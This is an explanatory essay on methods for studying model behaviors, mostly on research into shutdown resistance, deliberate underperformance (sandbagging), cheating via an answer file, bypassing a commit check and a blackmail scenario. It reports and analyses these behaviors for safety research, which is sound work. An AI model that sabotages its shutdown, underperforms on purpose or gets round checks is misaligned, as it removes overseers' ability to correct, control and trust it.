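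Many of GPT-J's errors in addition are not noise, so the usual reply that noise has no mechanism worth describing does not apply to them. That reply is fair when errors really are noise. An untrained model with random weights also produces answers, and a full explanation of them would amount to a list of the weights.

A little more than half of GPT-J's wrong answers to addition problems were numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of these numbers were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high. If the errors were spread evenly over the other possible sums, those two answers would account for about 1%. The pattern is also evidence against the model merely estimating the size of the sum, because an answer off by exactly ten has the right last digit.

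Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the errors of ten to the last stage of the addition, where the model converts the helix into an answer. The logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so they are also higher for the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer. A slight overall bias toward smaller numbers would explain why the model's answers are more often too low than too high. Failing to carry the one would also make an answer ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to ten or more, and they found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others.

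When GPT-J gives a wrong number for a sum, the number is usually off by ten. This pattern is itself a robust behavior, since it occurs far more often than it would by chance and the claim is specific enough to be proved false. Researchers can therefore study failures, provided they first confirm that the failures have a pattern. This is harder on a two-choice task, where there is only one way to be wrong, so a researcher has to find questions that the model keeps getting wrong however they are worded.

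## A misread case: shutdown resistance and deliberate underperformance

The behaviors that worry safety researchers usually involve many tokens, unlike choosing a name, adding two numbers or picking the letter of an answer, which each come down to one. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it acts, and as an agent it also runs commands, reads the results and continues from there. If such a model disables the script that is about to shut it down, no pair of tokens captures what happened, so the logit difference is of little use.

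### Counting rollouts

Researchers instead run the model many times on the same task and count how often the behavior appears. They call one complete run a rollout. If the behavior appears in a fraction p of n rollouts, the standard error of that rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a behavior appears in 60% of 100 rollouts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. Halving the standard error takes 400 rollouts in total.

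The formula fails when the behavior never appears, because it then gives an error of zero. A behavior with a true rate of 3% would be absent from 100 rollouts about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if the behavior appears in none of n rollouts, its true rate is unlikely to be above 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 rollouts and 0.3% for 1,000.

A single transcript gives very little evidence of how often a model does something. In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh gave the open model Kimi K2.5 a puzzle in which it had to find a secret number from unreliable hints. The model cheated by reading the answer file in 6 of 99 rollouts. When they kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six and sampled the rest again, the model cheated in 25 of 29 rollouts. Rollouts used to estimate a rate therefore have to start from the beginning, because many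 continuations of one opening mostly measure how the model behaves after that opening.

Two other parts of the check need replacing. Sabotage has no chance level, so researchers measure a baseline rate by running a control version of the task without the suspected motive. They also replace contrastive prompts with prompt counterfactuals, which are reruns with one part of the prompt or environment changed to test whether that part caused the behavior. Isolating a single change is harder here than when swapping one landmark for another, because changing one sentence in a page of instructions can alter how the model interprets the rest.

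### Shutdown resistance

In July 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, published *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*. They had models solve a series of simple math problems and, partway through, notified each model that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. Commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model can't finish its task if it allows the shutdown. In response, the researchers tried four clearer prompts. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

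This behavior was robust by the standards of the check because it was frequent, appeared in several models, and persisted when the wording changed. Schlatter and colleagues considered a drive to finish the task and a preference for survival as possible causes, but wrote that they couldn't say for certain why the models did it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda took up that question in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment and began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read. The model had to call a command to get each problem, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it received a warning that the next call would trigger a shutdown. They ran 1,000 rollouts in each of five conditions.

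| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action except immediately making the next call as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure. This difference helps explain why Gemini complied 84% of the time in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests but every time in Palisade's.

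When the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers later compared the setting to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early might reasonably assume this is the next puzzle.

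The third condition changed two things at once, setting the priority and telling the model to keep calling the command. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes made no call at all, apparently as its way of accepting the shutdown, so some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from explaining how to comply. The last condition is more convincing because it leaves the original instructions unchanged. A model with a strong drive to keep running would have as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before.

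The clarified prompts also worked on o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which complied in all 500 rollouts. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week research sprint repeated part of this test on o4-mini using Palisade's code. The model resisted in 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modeled on the clarified ones. Palisade had reported 23.4% resistance over 1,000 runs with its prompt. The gap between the two rates is about twice its standard error, so chance could just barely explain it.

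### What the shutdown result leaves open

A model that complies with shutdown 100% of the time can still have a weak preference for survival, because the preference may be too weak to change the outcome. Zhang and Nanda ran into a similar limit when a probability was already close to zero and could barely fall further. A test is more sensitive when the model is undecided, and Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade had run one under those conditions. They warned models that this was their only copy and that after a shutdown they would "never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model they tested, but they called the prompt particularly unrealistic and thought the models probably recognized it as fiction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that both sets of results are compatible with a mild preference, and argue that the environment is too noisy to measure one.

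Their tests also didn't cover xAI's Grok 4, the model whose resistance was hardest to reduce. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes a later Palisade study of thirteen models, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown mattered more than the task lowered its rate only to 67%, but telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%. Thorstad considers the results weak evidence that models resist when both the request and its reasons are clear. That seems right, although the drop from 67% to 2% also shows how much a conclusion can depend on finding the right wording for an instruction.

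Critics commenting on the DeepMind post raised a different objection. A model might resist shutdown because avoiding it helps with almost any goal, yet still give way to a sufficiently firm instruction. On this view, clarifying the prompt overrides the worrying reasoning but doesn't show that it was absent. Another commenter doubted that the original warning was very ambiguous, since someone told to let a visitor take their pen during a math quiz wouldn't normally hide the pen.

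Nanda replied by distinguishing a model that avoids shutdown to finish its current task from one that seeks to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the first motive could explain everything observed, and that the case was no longer evidence for the second. His critic thought the first motive was dangerous anyway, because a model could work out again that survival is useful every time it received a goal. Nanda was less worried, as long as developers can state overriding limits in plain language and get models to obey them.

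They disagree much more about how dangerous the behavior is than about what the experiment found. "The model resists shutdown" was true of the original runs, but "the model resists shutdown that interferes with an unfinished task" is closer to what the researchers observed. The narrower description also correctly predicts the result in the last row of the table.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz and Singh (2026) gave DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, an arithmetic test and a documentation file containing a rule that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. R1 can score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 59.3% of rollouts (60.5% in the post's chart). As a control, they reversed the rule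 so that low scores brought the penalty. R1 then scored 50% or less in only 5 of 432 rollouts (1.2%), so inability did not cause the low scores under the original rule.

R1's chain of thought suggested that it was trying to do what the user wanted, not protect itself. The user's message began with "We want to determine whether you can be deployed". R1 often quoted this sentence next to the 50% rule and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

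Kroiz and Singh tested this reading with two prompt counterfactuals. Both removed the sentence about deployment and made the documentation longer. In the first, a comment above the rule also told models to ignore it because it was for developers only. The second moved the rule to a changelog, with a note that it still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it during the test. R1's rate fell to 6.5% with the first and 4.2% with the second.

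These rates can be put on a scale like the one for activation patching:

share removed = (original rate − new rate) / (original rate − floor).

With a floor of 1.2%, the two changes removed about 91% and 95% of the underperformance. The researchers also tried a more obvious change, adding a sentence that said they wanted an accurate picture of the model's "maximum mathematical capabilities". That removed only about 42%, and R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 rollouts (35%). In many of those rollouts, R1 acknowledged the sentence and then reasoned its way to underperforming anyway. A researcher who had tried only that sentence might have concluded that confusion was a minor cause.

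The same two changes cut o3's rate from 31.6% to 0%, and Kroiz and Singh wrote that confusion fully explained the behavior in both models. Bronson Schoen, who worked on an earlier and more detailed study of sandbagging in o3, disputed this in the comments on their methods post. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its skills, but not when a high score had other consequences. Singh replied that only a threat to deployment conflicts with the user's opening sentence, so confusion could produce the same pattern. Schoen then produced results from prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs each. The pattern remained in many of them, and Singh agreed that this answered the objection.

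Singh stood by the conclusion about R1 but called the case for confusion in o3 "far from conclusive" and regretted the stronger wording. This position is fair because the explanation for R1 is based on its readable reasoning as well as the counterfactuals, while OpenAI doesn't release o3's full chain of thought. The two studies also used somewhat different documentation, so o3 may have been confused in one and avoiding the consequences in the other.

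Schoen's broader objection was that some combination of changes will almost always make a bad behavior disappear, so its disappearance proves little. Singh answered that the changes targeted confusion without telling the model to do well, and that he had designed them for R1 and applied them to o3 only once. This is a good defense against the charge that he searched for a convenient result, but a weaker one if the concern is that the changes did more than he intended. A comment telling models to ignore the rule might clarify what the user wants, but might also make the model give less weight to the threat.

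### Choosing an environment

After building more than 20 environments, Kroiz and Singh proposed five principles for designing them, each with a test.

| Principle | Test |
|---|---|
| The cause is uncertain | Run several models, including the most capable available. If none shows the behavior, the environment isn't ready. If their reasoning immediately points to one cause, it may not be worth studying. |
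| The behavior is surprising | Check whether a well-known tendency, such as trained honesty, already predicts it. |
| The user's intent is clear | Clarify the priorities. If the behavior disappears, ambiguity probably caused it. |
| Nothing nudges the model | Check whether the environment supplies both the bad action and a reason for it. |
| The setting is realistic | Ask whether a reasonable person would think it could really happen. |

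They use the shutdown environment as a good example of the first principle and a bad example of the third. The secret-number puzzle is surprising but unrealistic, since no competent tester would leave the path to the answer in the puzzle's code. In a third environment, a model editing a funding email discovers that the main client uses the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. This setting is realistic and free of nudges, but it isn't surprising that a model trained to be honest and ethical might warn the investors.

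The first two principles conflict less than they seem to with Nanda's 2022 advice to pick something common in the training data that a short program could do, because a researcher can be sure that a behavior happens without knowing why. Its rate should be clear while its cause is still open. Meeting both conditions is hard in practice, because dramatic threats and conflicting orders make the behavior more frequent but also add explanations unrelated to the motive under study. Removing them may leave very little of the behavior, as it did with R1.

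Kroiz and Singh say that, in their experience, current models are generally "not misaligned enough" to show such behaviors consistently unless the setup is contrived. They make an exception for cheating and deception in realistic coding tasks, which they consider more promising to study.

Their later work moves in that direction. *If We Had a Misalignment Warning Shot, Would We Be Able to Tell?* (2026) recommends choosing motives that models reliably acquire in training, such as seeking reward or avoiding effort, and lists scheming and self-preservation as poor choices. It prefers a robust motive to "fragile but dramatic behavior". It also drops surprise from the list of criteria and adds a requirement that the model have a legitimate way to act, because a bad action reveals little if the model had no alternative.

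In the post's own example, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but a check blocked the commit because of existing errors. In 13% of rollouts the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and it often remarked in its reasoning on how much work the errors would take to fix. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if the cause was laziness. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never recommended leaving the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it mistakenly believed they should stay. The researchers found no sign that it tried to hide the shortcut, but they treat this as weak evidence because the test may have been confusing. Although 13% is a low rate, it was enough to study because it changed predictably.

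*If We Had a Misalignment Warning Shot* also lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, removing a sentence that urged Claude Opus 4.1 to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut its blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The examples were chosen to show that this happens, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarming behavior is benign, but they are still a good reason to test ordinary explanations first.

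### When a counterfactual misleads

A prompt counterfactual can fail by barely changing the thing it targets, as R1's response to the added sentence about maximum capabilities illustrates. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes two other ways it can fail.

Changing a prompt to test one cause of a behavior can introduce another. When the researchers presented the secret-number puzzle to Kimi K2 Thinking as a casual game instead of an evaluation, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also led the model to look for a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so the effect of the evaluation framing may be larger than the 20-point drop.

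A strong cause can also hide a weaker one. In the funding-email task, Kimi K2.5 warned the investors in 65% of rollouts. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered this only to 59%. After the researchers removed several stronger reasons to warn them, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Testing one factor at a time would have missed most of the effect.

For these reasons, Kroiz and Singh recommend reading the chain of thought for hypotheses, testing them with counterfactuals, and then checking whether methods that could fail in different ways agree. They used only black-box methods. *Model Incrimination* (2026), the group's paper on six such environments, follows the same order and reports that these simple methods are highly effective.

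### Nanda's pragmatic turn

The shutdown case influenced how Nanda thinks about interpretability. In his September 2025 advice to newcomers, he described it as a project that began with simple black-box techniques and never needed anything fancier. He also listed finding circuits for their own sake among the field's past fads. In an interview that year with Robert Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he said the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, because he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

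His team at Google DeepMind formally announced the change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety, with progress measured on test tasks. Under this approach, researchers should first try simple methods, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought, and add complexity only when those fail.

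The first check can now turn out to be the whole investigation. Researchers didn't need to patch activations to learn that Gemini would shut down once its task was done. The choice of which behavior to study also changes, because a 13% tendency to cut corners may deserve more attention than a grammatical task that a model gets right 99% of the time.

Researchers still need a reliable behavior before they investigate its cause. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* automates this step with an AI agent that investigates misbehavior found in audits. The agent first rebuilds the scenario and adjusts it until the behavior "recurs reliably", and only then tests hypotheses about the cause. Nanda's older advice to look for inputs that break a behavior also still applies, because a good prompt counterfactual is such an input.

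The new approach depends heavily on readable reasoning. *If We Had a Misalignment Warning Shot* warns that researchers will need other ways to generate hypotheses if future models reason less openly. This difficulty already appears in the dispute over o3, whose behavior was frequent. Two teams had varied the prompts carefully, but without o3's full chain of thought they couldn't determine why the behavior happened. The pragmatic approach would still have a researcher examine the model's internals in such a case, where the behavior is firmly established and simple methods can't explain it further.
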